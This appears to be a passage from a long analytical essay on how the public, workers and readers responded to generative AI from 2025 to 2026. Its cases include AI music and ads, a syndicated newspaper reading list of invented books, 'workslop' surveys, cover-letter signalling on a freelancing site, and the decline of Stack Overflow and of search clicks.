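The Velvet Sundown appeared on Spotify in June 2025 with two albums of gentle 1970s-style rock and no disclosure that it used AI. The band's page named four members, but nobody could find any trace of them. Listeners and journalists suspected AI, and the streaming service Deezer flagged the music as AI-made. A man calling himself Andrew Frelon posed as the band's spokesman and denied that it used AI. He then told Rolling Stone that it did, and later admitted that he had nothing to do with the band. In July the band's Spotify page was rewritten to describe a "synthetic music project". Spotify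 left the songs up, and by then the band had over a million monthly listeners, more than before the controversy.

The most prominent case in games concerned a few background textures in *Clair Obscur: Expedition 33*. The Indie Game Awards, which bar entries made with generative AI, named it game of the year and best debut in December 2025, then withdrew both prizes two days later. Its developer, the French studio Sandfall Interactive, had told the organisers that it used no generative AI, but it had used some during production. AI-made placeholder textures were still in the game when it went on sale in April, and the studio replaced them within days.

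The objection to *Clair Obscur* was therefore partly about a false statement and only slightly about what players saw. The game had sold about five million copies by October, before the dispute, so most of those buyers had no chance to react to it. The game had also won game of the year at the larger Game Awards a week before the Indie Game Awards.

### Money, regard or a bad film

*Constructing Legitimacy in the Age of AI Advertising* (2026), a master's thesis from Aalborg University in Denmark, examined about 280 YouTube comments on Coca-Cola's AI ad and a Pepsi commercial that people saw as its human-made rival. Commenters complained that Coca-Cola was saving money at the expense of actors and film crews, that it showed its customers little regard, or simply that the ad was bad. Many called the ad emotionally empty, visually unstable or socially irresponsible, and commenters often credited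 Pepsi's with effort and care.

Duolingo users were reacting to a letter and had not yet seen any lessons produced under the new policy, so bad results cannot explain their anger. Nor do bad results fully explain the reaction to Coca-Cola's ads. If people had objected only to clumsy pictures in 2024, better ones should have calmed them in 2025, but one LinkedIn user called the new ad "even worse than last year". Thakar may have exaggerated the improvement, however, and better animation need not make a better film. eye square's *Coca-Cola’s Christmas Advertising with Generative AI*, which summarizes a test of both ads with 766 consumers, stresses that point. Eye square sells such research to advertisers.

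Poor quality explains customers' objections to the McDonald's ad better than their objections to the other ads. But AI ads are not always worse than human ones. In the *LLM-Generated Ads* (2025) experiments, participants who preferred the AI-made version often praised its more sophisticated message or how well its picture suited the words. They tended to call the human-written ads relatable, simple and direct.

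It is harder to tell whether people object to AI ads because of lost jobs or because the company seems not to care. The researchers Chang-Won Choi and Robert Magee argue that people resent AI when it looks like an unnecessary shortcut. In the University of Mississippi's *Ole Miss Study Explores Why Some AI Ads Fail While Others Succeed* (2026), they contrast the 2025 Christmas ad with Create Real Magic, a 2023 Coca-Cola project in which fans made their own pictures with the company's logo. People liked that project and could easily see why it needed AI, which suggests that they object to a company not making an effort rather than to AI itself. But no film crew lost a job to Create Real Magic, so someone who cares only about jobs would have been happy with it too.

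A Lenovo ad from May 2026 is a slightly better test. It openly used AI to show a chicken coop designed by the footballer David Beckham, which an ordinary crew could presumably have built and filmed. *Dream machine* (2026), a book-length essay enthusiastic about AI in creative work, describes the response as warm, though this is one writer's impression of one ad. If that impression is right, viewers will accept some loss of work for film crews when the joke is good and the ad isn't trying to fool them.

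An experiment could do better by showing everyone the same Christmas ad with different accounts of how the company made it:

- a film crew made it without AI;
- the company used AI and dismissed the crew;
- the company used AI but paid the crew in full;
- the company used AI, paid the crew in full, and spent three months revising the film with them.

Suppose 10% of viewers are angry at a film made without AI, 50% at an AI version whose crew was dismissed, 40% at one whose crew was paid, and 15% at one whose crew was paid and spent three months on revisions. Paying the crew would reduce anger by 10 percentage points and the extra care by another 25, so care would matter more than money. The 5 points still separating the last version from the one without AI would be hostility to AI itself. The 10% angry at the version without AI would roughly measure how bad the film was. Without a test like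 this, an angry comment about a "soulless" ad could be about the crew's treatment, a lack of care, AI itself or a bad film.

### Audiences who were not told

System1, a company that sells advertising tests, showed the 2024 Coca-Cola ad to a panel without telling them it was AI-made. They gave it 5.9 stars, the highest possible score. The only negative emotion anyone reported was contempt, at 3%. The 2025 ad also got 5.9, and System1's *AI or No AI, Coke Gets the Christmas Love* reported that only a few comments criticised the AI. System1 thought Coca-Cola was wise not to mention AI in the ad, although The Grocer had reported an on-screen label. Either System1 tested a version without the label, or the label was very easy to miss.

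Coca-Cola relied on results like these when it dismissed the complaints. In Briefly's *Why Coca-Cola keeps pushing the limits of generative AI despite backlash*, another executive, Islam ElDessouky, called the film "one of our top-tested ads in history". But System1 had given both the original ad and the AI version its maximum score of 5.9, so the test cannot show whether the AI version is worse. In December 2026, Retail Times' *AI takes Christmas crown but human creativity dominates System1 final Christmas rankings* reported that nine brands had reached the maximum that year. Coca-Cola's AI-generated truck ad came top in Britain, but it was the only ad in the top ten made with generative AI.

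System1 gave most of the credit to the lorries, the music and decades of repetition. Its senior vice president of marketing, Vanessa Chin, told MediaPost that Coca-Cola could have reused the original campaign and avoided the backlash. Responses also differed by age, which the average does not show. iSpot, which sells ad measurement, found that viewers aged 16 to 20 responded less positively to one of Coca-Cola's AI ads, although many of them still enjoyed it.

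Counts of posts also give conflicting measures of how angry people were. According to ContentGrip's *Coca-Cola’s AI holiday ad sparks backlash again*, the media-monitoring company CARMA found that positive posts fell from 23.8% to 10.2% of the total, while negative posts rose only from 31.4% to 32%. Marketing-Interactive published a different count for the same 2025 campaign, in which 93.8% of posts were neutral and 1.5% negative. The share of negative posts in the first count is about 21 times the share in the second. Media-monitoring companies sell these counts to brands that worry about their reputations, and a brand can use them to support nearly any decision.

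### Listeners who cannot tell

Music listeners usually are not told when a track is AI-made. In October 2025 the polling firm Ipsos, working for Deezer, played 9,000 people in eight countries two AI-made tracks and one human-made one. Deezer announced that 97% could not tell the difference. The company has a commercial interest in the result, because it promotes itself as the service that labels AI music and has since offered its detection software to others.

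The 97% failure rate is worse than chance if listeners had to classify all three tracks correctly to pass. Someone guessing at random would then pass 12.5% of the time, but only 3% of the participants did. A person who calls four tracks in five human-made, whatever they hear, would pass about 3% of the time (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.8). So the result is more consistent with listeners assuming that music is human-made unless something sounds wrong than with random guessing.

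Listeners will therefore probably assume that a band like The Velvet Sundown is human, so a high number of streams before it admits to using AI is not evidence that people accept AI music. The listeners it gained during the controversy are also hard to interpret, because Spotify's monthly figure counts anyone who has played one track in the past 28days, including people who were only curious and people whose playlist happened to include a song. Some streams come from automated accounts used to collect royalties. In January 2026 Deezer reported that up to 85% of streams of fully AI-made music on its service in 2025 were fraudulent in this way.

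### Sales of Coke

Coca-Cola raised its North American prices by 4% in the last quarter of 2025, while the second AI ad was running, according to Durbin's *Your Coke cost 4% more in North America last quarter* (2026). Its sales volume there still rose 1%, after several quarters of flat or falling sales, according to WOKV. Executives said on the *KO Q4 2025 Earnings Call* that the Coca-Cola brand itself had grown, so the growth was not only in water and sports drinks. By the third quarter of 2026, volume was flat in North America and up 5% worldwide, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Coca-Cola Q3 2026* (2026).

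These figures rule out a large boycott but not a small one. Suppose the ad angered 2% of customers, and half of those drank a tenth less Coke as a result. Sales would fall by 0.1%, which nobody could detect in a quarter when the company also changed its prices and launched a vanilla flavour. The ad could equally have raised sales slightly. McDonald's removed its ad so quickly that any effect on its Dutch sales would be even harder to detect.

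### Duolingo's users

The best evidence that a backlash lost a company customers comes from Duolingo, where von Ahn told investors in August 2025 that his comments about AI had dampened user growth. The table shows year-over-year growth in daily users, using monthly figures from Slashdot's *Duolingo Stock Plummets After Slowing User Growth, Possibly Caused By 'AI-First' Backlash* and quarterly figures from Customer Experience Dive and CCStartup.

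| Period | Growth in daily users |
|---|---|
| February 2025 | 56% |
| March 2025 | 53% |
| April 2025 | 41% |
| May 2025 | 40% |
| June 2025 | 37% |
| October–December 2025 | 30% |
| January–March 2026 | 21% |

Growth fell most in April, by 12 points. Von Ahn published the memo on April 28, so it could have affected only the last two or three days of that month. Growth fell another 4 points over May and June. Most of the spring slowdown must therefore have had another cause.

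In the autumn Duolingo reported 50.5 million daily users, 700,000 fewer than analysts had forecast, and TribLive attributed the weak growth partly to the backlash. If the memo caused the whole shortfall, it reduced daily users by about 1.4%. The effect could be larger, because analysts had probably already lowered their forecasts. Other plausible causes of the slowdown include pressure on free users to pay, which the company later decided to ease, and competition from AI tools that can teach or translate languages. Duolingo still grew to 56.5 million daily users in early 2026, nearly 10 million more than a year before.

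### When anger cost customers

Duolingo's critics were unusually well placed to act. Many used the app every day, could delete it in seconds, and could post a screenshot to prove it. They also objected to the company's plan for all of its lessons, so avoiding one bad product would not have helped. Even so, Duolingo probably lost only a small percentage of its users, and that loss is hard to separate from a slowdown that had already begun.

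The anger at Coca-Cola predicted very little about sales. Most people who buy a Coke do not think about who animated its ads, and many viewers never noticed the AI label. People can also despise the ad and still like the drink. The Velvet Sundown had almost no established fans to lose, so the scandal was good publicity. Most buyers of *Clair Obscur* had paid before they heard about the AI-generated textures.

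Companies may still respond to complaints that have not measurably reduced their sales. Coca-Cola changed direction in America, and Levi's released a clay-animated Christmas campaign in November 2026. The Levi's campaign celebrated handmade craft, according to Karlovitch (2026) in *Levi’s claymation holiday campaign celebrates handmade craft amid AI bloat*, and followed a back-to-school campaign that had brought in less demand than the company expected. Levi's presumably thinks some customers will pay attention to handmade work, even if hardly anyone has stopped buying Coke because of its AI-made advertisements.

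## The charge that nobody cares, 2025

In May 2025 two American newspapers distributed a summer supplement that hardly anyone seemed to have read closely, including the people who made and sold it. "Heat Index" ran to more than 50 pages and came with The Philadelphia Inquirer on Thursday 15 May and the Chicago Sun-Times on Sunday 18 May. Ten of the 15 books it recommended did not exist.

The reading list credited invented books to real authors. MPR News' *How an AI-generated summer reading list got published in major newspapers* mentions *Tidewater Dreams*, supposedly by Isabel Allende, and *The Rainmakers*, supposedly by Percival Everett, who won that year's Pulitzer Prize for fiction. The supplement also gave some experts false affiliations. *At Least Two Newspapers Syndicated AI Garbage* (Beres and Warzel, 2025) quotes a Cornell University spokesperson as saying that a food anthropologist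 cited in the supplement did not work there. Mark Ellison, quoted on hammock etiquette as an official of Great Smoky Mountains National Park, is a real person who once wrote an article about hammocks for North Carolina's tourism board, but he has never worked for the park service.

### From the writer to the reader

Marco Buscaglia, a freelance writer in Chicago, assembled the supplement in February for King Features, a Hearst company that sells comics, puzzles and columns to newspapers. He asked ChatGPT for book recommendations. 404 Media's *Chicago Sun-Times Prints AI-Generated Summer Reading List With Books That Don't Exist* first reported the case and quoted him as saying, "I can't believe I missed it because it's so obvious." He said he normally checked the chatbot's answers but had not done so this time. He sent King Features his first draft, which it apparently accepted without substantial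 changes.

King Features had a strict policy against using AI to create material, and said Buscaglia had not disclosed that he used it. Violations of such a policy go unnoticed unless the writer admits them or an editor checks the work. Bauder (2025) reported in *Newspaper fires writer who used AI to create a summer reading list* that it was unclear who at King Features was responsible for editing Buscaglia.

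The newspapers assumed that King Features had checked the supplement. Victor Lim, an executive at the company that owns the Sun-Times, said in 404 Media's *Viral AI-Generated Summer Guide Printed by Chicago Sun-Times* that nobody at his company had reviewed it. The company had never reviewed King Features' inserts, because they came from a newspaper publisher that presumably had its own editors. The Philadelphia Inquirer's newsroom had no part in the supplement either, according to the paper's *A syndicated supplement published in The Inquirer had AI-generated content* (2025). Martha Bayne, a former editor at the weekly Chicago Reader, explained that newspapers buy such pages as a business decision, to wrap around advertisements. The pages bypass the newsroom, and the contract often requires the paper to print them unchanged.

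Readers, in turn, could rely on the newspaper's name, since the cover read "Chicago Sun-Times". Axios' *Sun-Times fallout* (2025) noted that papers usually label licensed material. In a statement reprinted in Miller (2025), *Sun-Times in AI flap*, the Sun-Times said it was unacceptable that it had not told readers where the section came from.

People can reasonably skip a check they believe someone else has done. Suppose it takes an hour to look up a list of 15 books, and an editor believes that a colleague has already done so and lets a false title through in one list out of 100. She would expect to spend 100 hours catching one bad list, and might sensibly use that time for something else. But if her colleague hasn't looked, and the writer used a chatbot that invents titles, she would find a false title in almost every list she checked. Her decision depends on what she believes about her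 colleague, so it is weak evidence of how much she cares.

This doesn't excuse everyone. Belshaw's *It's so emblematic of the moment we're in* quotes an apology from Melissa Bell, the chief executive of Chicago Public Media, which owns the Sun-Times, in which she wrote that at every step "people made choices to allow this to happen." Anybody who sold or printed the supplement could have sent one email asking who had edited it.

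### "The Who Cares Era"

The Chicago writer Dan Sinker gave a simpler explanation in *The Who Cares Era*, an essay posted on 23 May. He argued that neither the writer nor the editors, business staff or production staff had cared. Since it took two days for anyone to discover the fakes, he wrote, "the reader didn't care either." Sinker thought this typical of a time "where completely disposable things are shoddily produced for people to mostly ignore."

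Sinker's complaint centred on AI, which he called a mediocrity machine that pulls everything towards an average. He took the popularity of chatbots as a sign that most people will settle for good enough. But he knew people, mostly programmers, who cared about their work and had used AI to make something real, and he thought it too easy to blame everything on AI. The year before, he had spent two months discussing a deeply reported podcast about the multiverse with a well-funded production company, which gradually turned the idea into a daily chat show about the internet. He imagined the show's audience half-listening at double speed while texting a friend. He also accused the Trump administration of not caring about the public services it was cutting.

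Sinker had recently helped judge hundreds of applications that asked people to draw on their own experience. Dozens shared nearly identical phrasing, which he attributed to chatbots. He felt crushed until he came to some that people had plainly written themselves. He advised readers to make things, even rough ones, and to give other people's work their full attention.

The essay persuaded many people, but its evidence doesn't fully support its claim. A person who has a chatbot write a complaint to the gas company may still labour over a wedding speech, so the number of chatbot users can't show how many people have stopped caring about writing. Only dozens of the hundreds of applications in his own pile sounded alike, although some of the other applicants may have used AI less obviously. "Nobody cared" also combines separate charges against makers, publishers and audiences, who had different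 reasons for what they did.

### Makers with too little time

Buscaglia was a poor example of a maker who didn't care. He told the Inquirer that he felt horrible for the people he had embarrassed and should have taken more time. He edited and proofread for AT&T by day and did his freelance work late at night. He told Beres and Warzel that he had seen rates as low as $15 for 500 words.

Suppose a freelancer gets $15 for 500 words on summer reading. Writing about books he knows takes an hour, and confirming the titles takes ten minutes, so he earns about $13 an hour, or $15 if he skips the check. Then he gets a chatbot, which drafts the piece in five minutes. It may recommend books he has never heard of, so checking now takes half an hour. He earns about $26 an hour if he checks and $180 if he doesn't. The chatbot has doubled his hourly pay for careful work, but skipping the check now multiplies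 that pay by seven, when it used to raise it by a sixth. He could therefore check less often even if he cares as much as before.

People's care also depends on who will read their work. In Almog, Lippman and Martin (2026), *When an AI Judges Your Work*, participants in an online experiment did a real work task after learning whether an AI or people would evaluate it. Those with an AI evaluator produced more, but their work was worse than that of people with human evaluators who had produced the same amount, whether humans or AI models graded it. They were also more likely to use outside tools such as chatbots, though this did not appear to explain the difference in quality. So when readers leave their reading to AI, writers can become less careful too, because they have less reason to get the details right.

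*The Fabricated Front* (2026), a study of generative AI and workplace performance, quotes an office worker who wrote to a colleague as if prompting a chatbot. The colleague seemed to paste everything into one anyway, so the worker thought it would be simpler to "skip the middleman". Other people in the study put a good deal of work into adding signs of human effort to AI-written text, including deliberate mistakes. They evidently believed their colleagues still cared whether a person had written it.

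### Workslop

The best-known evidence of carelessness at work is about "workslop", a word that researchers at the coaching company BetterUp and at Stanford University introduced in September 2025. Axios' *AI "workslop" sabotages productivity, study finds* (2025) quotes their description of it as AI-made work that "appears polished but lacks real substance". Workslop resembles the slop on Facebook, except that the recipient usually cannot ignore it.

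*Workslop*, the project's research paper, reports a representative survey of 962 full-time desk workers in the United States. Of these, 38% said they had received workslop from colleagues and that dealing with it took them about 3.4 hours a month on average. They also thought less of the colleagues who sent it. Of all those surveyed, 52.7% admitted sending some themselves.

BetterUp's page *Workslop is the new busywork. And it's costing millions* uses figures from 1,150 workers to put the cost at $186 a month per employee and $9 million a year for a company of 10,000 people. The $9 million total is correct only if the $186 applies just to the 40% who had received workslop in the previous month, because $186 a month for all 10,000 people comes to about $22 million a year. The page also advertises BetterUp's "Human Transformation Platform" to companies that want better results from AI, so BetterUp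 has a commercial interest in a large number.

The loss looks smaller as a share of working time. A full-time employee works roughly 160 hours a month, so 3.4 hours is about 2% of a recipient's time. The average across all workers surveyed is about 1.3 hours, or less than 1%. The figures also depend on people's memories and their opinions of what counts as workslop. Most importantly, the survey did not measure how much time workers used to lose to bad memos people wrote without AI, so it can't show that work has become worse.

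The admissions are more convincing than the complaints, because people are quick to find fault with a colleague's report but have little reason to invent faults in their own. Someone who admits to sending "some" workslop may have sent only one lazy email. But in *Why People Create AI "Workslop"* (Niederhoffer, Robichaux and Hancock, 2026), one in ten respondents said that at least half of the AI-generated work they sent colleagues was unhelpful, low-effort or of low quality.

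Niederhoffer and colleagues blame managers more than staff. The main reason people gave for sending poor work was that they were overstretched, and 41% of respondents said their leaders encouraged them to use AI without detailed instructions. One executive complained that their company valued quantity and the use of AI above quality. Sending workslop was then a way to show obedience. This explanation is plausible and fits the survey, but it also suits BetterUp, which sells coaching to companies and whose chief executive is one of the three authors. Niederhoffer and colleagues also report that trust within a team "reduced workslop by 61%", but a survey like this shows only that teams with more trust had less workslop. Someone who already dislikes their team may both trust it less and take less care over what they send it.

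Later surveys found similar complaints but don't establish how common the problem is. Zapier, which sells automation software, surveyed more than 1,100 AI users at large companies. Tech Newsday's *Survey shows workers spend up to 4.5 hours a week* (2026) reported that 92% felt more productive with AI, and that they spent an average of more than half a workday each week fixing its mistakes. That is several times BetterUp's figure, but the two surveys measured different things. An employee who spends an hour correcting a chatbot's draft before sending it is being careful, but the draft becomes workslop if she sends it uncorrected and a colleague has to spend that hour.

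Choudhuri, Meijer and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?*, interviewed 22 people at Microsoft and surveyed another 1,534. Most of the researchers work at Microsoft, which sells AI tools to offices, but they accept that effort one worker saves can become work for a colleague, and cite the workslop survey as an example. The people they studied cared who was responsible for a piece of work. In 59% of the explanations for their ratings of AI on qualities such as owning a result or sharing credit, respondents said that accountability had to stay with people. One wrote that "people need to stand behind what they produce."

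In June 2026 The Next Web's *Harvard Business Review warns AI 'workslop' is rotting companies from the inside* described two new articles about "knowledge decay", which argued that poor AI output enters the records a company relies on, so later decisions rest on worse information. This is plausible, because an invented sales figure in one report can be copied into others. The Next Web also repeats a cost of $9 million a year, but repeating the figure doesn't make it better supported.

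### Publishers and their filler

Newspapers were buying filler long before 2022. Defector's *Journalism's Slop Crisis Started Long Before That AI-Generated Summer Insert* argues that they need cheap, inoffensive words to sell advertisements around, because advertisers would rather appear beside a summer guide than a report on sexual abuse. As print advertising shrank, newsrooms shrank too, and outside material filled more of the paper. The supplement had over 50 pages, while the Inquirer's own Sunday issue had 34. Another Defector article noted that King Features had produced a very similar summer insert in 2023, with at least one item under Buscaglia's name.

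In March 2025, two months before the scandal, a fifth of the Sun-Times' staff accepted buyouts. The link critics drew between the two is indirect. Inserts never went through the newsroom, so the departed journalists would not have checked the supplement even if they had stayed. Cuts and falling income matter more because they make a newspaper more willing to buy ready-made pages and less able to refuse them.

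Bayne thought it silly to pretend that such supplements had ever been anything but "lowest-common-denominator filler". Human writers of summer book lists mostly copied book publishers' press kits, so the lists all looked alike. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks chatbots ruined a fine tradition. But press kits describe real books, so copying them kept the lists roughly accurate even when nobody cared whether they were. Copying was also once the cheapest way to fill a page. Using a chatbot is cheaper still, but it removes that protection against errors. The supplements' publishers could therefore print many more falsehoods in 2025 than in 2015 without being any less careful.

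The newspapers also had some warning. In 2023 Sports Illustrated was caught listing authors who did not exist, and the Gannett newspaper chain paused its AI-written sports stories after errors were found. A publisher that still printed 64 unread pages under its own name was risking its readers' trust to save money. Sinker's charge is therefore strongest against publishers, because they chose not to check the pages and, unlike an exhausted freelancer, asked readers to pay for their judgment.

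The scandal led the Sun-Times to promise more care. It told subscribers that it would not charge them for the edition, and said that it would identify licensed material in future and hold it to the same standards as its own. These promises suggest that the company cared at least somewhat about what readers thought.

Sinker's podcast story points to inattentive audiences, a cause that has little to do with newspapers. If most listeners are driving, cooking or texting, a producer who spends three months on reporting may attract no more of them than one who records two friends talking. Sinker also cites the writer Hanif Abdurraqib, who in 2025 recalled the money and time that went into his 90-minute 2021 podcast about a Fugees album and thought nobody would pay for it now. Both stories could have happened without AI. BetterUp's surveys of more than 400,000 employees show that habits of mind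 such as focus and strategic planning have declined by 2% to 6% since 2020. That decline began well before ChatGPT, though Niederhoffer and colleagues attribute it to several pressures, including burnout and the aftermath of the pandemic.

### What happened to cover letters

Unlike the argument about newspapers, a study of job applications has the same measurements from before and after ChatGPT. In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) examined about 61,000 small coding jobs posted on Freelancer.com between January 2021 and July 2024, which drew 2.7 million applications, each with a price and a short letter. They asked whether employers had treated the effort put into a letter as a sign of ability, and whether they still could.

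To measure how well a letter fitted a job, they had an AI model answer nine questions about it, scoring each answer 0, 1 or 2. Five questions were about tailoring, such as whether the worker had read the job post and understood the task. The other four were about general matters such as clear English. If *C* is the total for tailoring and *G* the total for the rest, the letter's score is

*s* = (18/28) × (2*C* + *G*),

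which runs from 0 to 18 and counts tailoring double. A worker who sent nearly the same letter to two employers got nothing for tailoring. The researchers also measured effort, by timing how long a worker took from first opening the job post to applying.

Before ChatGPT, letters that took longer to write tended to score higher, even among letters by the same worker. Among applications that employers seem to have considered, raising the score by one standard deviation (a typical difference between letters) improved a worker's chances as much as cutting the price by about $26, on jobs that paid between $30 and $250. Workers who had put more effort into their letters were also more likely to finish the job well. The letters were informative even though the average worker spent only a minute and a half on one.

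After ChatGPT, the average score rose from 5.2 to 7.5 while the average time fell from 88 seconds to 65. In letters written with the platform's own AI tool, less time went with a higher score, the reverse of the earlier pattern. By 2024 each extra point raised an employer's interest in the applicant by about two-thirds less than before. A typical difference in score was still worth about $15, so employers had not stopped reading the letters altogether. But the scores no longer predicted whether the worker would complete the job successfully.

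Galdin and Silbert then estimated what would happen if letters carried no information. They inferred each worker's ability from prices and effort before ChatGPT, then simulated a market in which employers saw only the price and the worker's record. Workers in the top fifth for ability were hired 19% less often, and those in the bottom fifth 14% more often. One reason is that able workers tend to need higher pay, and without a letter to show they are worth it, they lose jobs to people who can charge less.

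These percentages come from a simulation, and nobody has observed them in the real market. In the simulation, average wages dropped by 5% and workers as a group ended up worse off, but employers gained very slightly because lower wages more than made up for hiring less able people. Employers can therefore lose the means of recognising good work without losing money, which gives them little financial reason to fix the problem.

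*Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025; revised November 2026) examined employers' behavior more closely, using 5.8 million applications for web programming and marketing jobs on the same site. The applications were sent in the months around the launch of the site's AI letter-writing tool in April 2023. Workers' access to the tool depended on their membership plan, and employers could not tell who had used it. The correlation between a tailored letter and a callback, in which an employer contacts the applicant, fell by 52%. It also fell for letters written without the tool, and it fell further among experienced employers, who may have noticed sooner that every letter now seemed tailored to the job post.

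Employers stopped trusting letters and turned to evidence that was harder to fake. The correlation between callbacks and a worker's reputation score on the site, which summarises past jobs and reviews, rose by 22%. This suggests that employers still cared about finding good programmers. Galdin and Silbert's data also show them taking more trouble overall, considering about 17 applications per job after ChatGPT, compared with 12 before. But the average number of applications per job rose from 29 to 63, so a smaller share got any attention. The shift to reputation probably hurts newcomers most, because they have no past jobs to point to and can no longer make up for that with a thoughtful letter.

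Cui and colleagues found no change in total hiring, wages or the number of jobs completed. That limits how much damage the tool could have done, although their data cover only five months after the launch, and the tool wrote only 17% of the letters. Who was hired could also have changed without affecting the total.

Most workers who used the tool sent its draft with little or no editing. But workers who had written better letters before AI spent longer revising. Letters that were revised for longer were more likely to lead to a job offer, even among letters by the same person. This may be partly because people work harder on applications for jobs that suit them.

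### Readers who want to know and don't check

Sinker's evidence that readers didn't care was the two days between delivery and discovery. The gap was longer in Philadelphia, where the supplement appeared on a Thursday and the story broke the following Tuesday. But a reader who said nothing may have thrown the supplement away, believed it, or suspected a problem and not cared enough to act. Only the last of these supports Sinker's charge, and few people read a printed local paper closely enough to notice a problem.

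According to Defector, the discovery began when someone interested in books thought some of the titles sounded exciting and sent a photograph of the list to a friend who posts about books, asking whether they were real. The friend found that they weren't and began posting about it on the Monday. A subscriber who blogs as aphyr wrote to the paper that the supplement might contain "wholesale fabrications" and questioned its quotations from scientists. Another subscriber asked on Reddit what the point of paying for a printed newspaper was if it contained AI slop too.

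Other readers fit Sinker's description better. One commenter on Miller's political news site had read the supplement on the Sunday night and thought it sounded like AI, but only wondered about it. Another wrote that few people bought the Sun-Times and fewer read it, so "WHO CARES". A handful of comments can't show which attitude is more common. Neither can the date of discovery, because one curious reader is enough to expose a fake list, whatever everyone else thinks.

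Most people say they care when pollsters ask. The Pew Research Center surveyed about 5,000 Americans in June 2025 for *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society*, and 76% said it was extremely or very important to be able to tell whether pictures, videos or text were made by AI or by people. But 53% were not confident that they could. These answers do not fit a public indifferent to authorship, although it is easy to say that something is important.

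People can want to know who made something and still not check, because checking takes time. If someone sees 200 posts, pictures and articles a day and needs two minutes to trace the origin of each, checking them all would take more than six and a half hours. The same person might gladly read a label, which takes a second. Similarly, diners want clean kitchens but rely on inspectors to check them.

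Having every reader check separately is also wasteful. Looking up the 15 books on the list, at two minutes each, takes half an hour. If 2,000 readers did it, they would spend 1,000 hours on something an editor could have done once for all of them. Subscribers pay partly so that they don't have to check. The angry subscriber on Reddit understood this, and was complaining that the newspaper hadn't done its part.

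Sinker could reply that a preference nobody will spend two minutes on isn't worth much. Abel and Johnson's experiment gives him some support, since even the participants who said they would pay more for human writing did not reliably offer more. If care means attention and effort, most readers care very little about a work's origin. But the polls show that they would like somebody else to attend to it. This concern is weaker than Sinker wants, but it is enough to make them angry when they learn that nobody has.

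### Measuring a decline

People have long complained that standards are falling, as Baudelaire did about the camera and Sousa about the phonograph. In *The illusion of moral decline* (2023), the psychologists Adam Mastroianni and Daniel Gilbert found that people in at least 60 countries had been telling pollsters for some 70 years that morality was getting worse, while their ratings of the people around them had hardly changed. So the popularity of Sinker's essay is not evidence that he was right. He also compared ordinary work from 2025 with an exceptional podcast from 2021, a deep study of the Fugees.

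The many false alarms of the past don't mean this one is false, though, and care can be measured. It is hard to tell whether existing writers have become careless or careless new writers have arrived. Suppose a town's writers publish 100 articles a month and check them all. AI then lets other people publish 300 unchecked ones. The proportion of checked articles falls from 100% to 25%, although none of the original writers has changed. If nobody new arrives but the original writers stop checking half their articles, the proportion falls only to 50%, even though these writers do care less. A reader who sees only the articles would think care had declined more in the first case.

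Researchers would therefore have to follow the same writers or publishers from well before 2022 and record their effort as well as the result. Judging the text alone could give the wrong answer. On Freelancer.com, for example, the average letter began to look more attentive while the average worker spent less time on it.

Newspaper supplements would suit such a study. Researchers could draw 200 checkable statements each from summer guides published in 2005, 2015, 2021 and 2025, and have people who don't know the year check them. They would also need to know how many hours of editing each guide received. If errors rose steadily from 2005 to 2021, staff cuts and lost advertising would be the more likely cause. A jump after 2021, with no change in editing, would point to generative AI and support the idea that press kits had once protected careless publishers. Letters to the editor could provide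 a similar test of readers. If readers used to send ten letters for each invented fact and now send one, after allowing for the fall in circulation, that would support Sinker's charge against them better than a two-day delay does.

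## Readers and contributors withdraw from shared sites, 2023–2026

In March 2014 programmers posted 207,204 questions on Stack Overflow, a website where volunteers answer questions about code. In July 2026 they posted 1,442. Stack Overflow publishes its question counts, and several other shared sites keep similar records, so withdrawal from these sites is easier to measure than the loss of readers from a newspaper's summer supplement.

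Records from shared sites can show withdrawal, which means people reading, posting, checking or contributing less. Generative AI can cause it in at least three ways. A chatbot or search engine may answer questions well enough that people don't need to visit the site. Slop may make good material tiring to find. Volunteers may give up because people no longer notice their work or because they have too much of other people's work to check. Withdrawal is therefore not always a sign of hostility, since a programmer who leaves Stack Overflow for a chatbot presumably likes what the chatbot produces.

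### Questions that people now ask a chatbot

The table shows how many questions people asked on Stack Overflow, excluding deleted ones. PPC Land (2026) took the figures from the site's public database.

| Period | Questions |
|---|---|
| 2016 | 2,183,926 |
| 2020 | 1,855,259 |
| 2022 | 1,336,266 |
| 2023 | 788,512 |
| 2024 | 398,648 |
| 2025 | 108,981 |
| January–July 2026 | 12,322 |

The number of questions on Stack Overflow was already falling when ChatGPT came out at the end of November 2022. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Stack overflow is almost dead* dates the start of a faster decline to June 2020. Between 2020 and 2022 the number of questions dropped by 28%, or about 15% a year. At that rate the site would still have received about 817,000 questions in 2025, instead of 109,000, so the earlier trend would explain roughly two-fifths of the fall since 2022. That share is probably too high,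 because the pandemic had pushed up the figure for 2020.

People often blame the older decline on unfriendly moderators. PPC Land cites research on 968 posts by new users, 49% of which were closed, ignored or given negative scores without explanation. Chatbots don't treat beginners this way, and many programmers may have wanted to leave for years but had nowhere better to go.

After ChatGPT's launch, people seem to have taken routine problems to the chatbot and brought some harder ones to Stack Overflow. Knowledge at Wharton describes a study of 9.3 million questions from 2018 to 2023, which found that questions combining technical topics in a new way rose by 3.9% after the launch, or about 1,672 a month. That rise came in the first year or so, and by July 2026 Stack Overflow was receiving fewer than 1,672 questions a month in total.

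### Searches that end on the results page

Since May 2024 Google has shown AI-written summaries, called AI Overviews, above the links on many American results pages. Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026) tracked the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025 for *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*. These people clicked on an ordinary result in 15% of visits to pages without a summary and in 8% of visits to pages with one. They clicked on a source cited in the summary in only 1% of visits to pages with one. They ended their browsing session after 26% of visits to pages with a summary, compared with 16% of visits to pages without one.

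But summaries appear more often for some searches than others. Someone who asks how long to boil an egg is likely to see one, and may never have intended to click on anything. Chapekis and colleagues still found a difference after allowing for the length and wording of the search, but they did not claim that the summaries caused it. They also had to rerun the searches in April to see which produced a summary, so they probably misclassified some.

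*Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic* (Agarwal and Sen, 2026) reports an experiment in which over 1,000 people installed a browser extension that removed Google's AI summaries for a randomly chosen group. Agarwal and Sen wrote in ProMarket that when a summary appeared, it reduced clicks on ordinary results by 39.8% and increased the number of searches without any click by 34.5%. According to Agarwal (2026), people searched just as often either way. PPC Land adds that they did not rate the experience any better with summaries, which would be surprising if the summaries saved them effort. The study lasted two weeks, and people willing to install such an extension may not search like everyone else.

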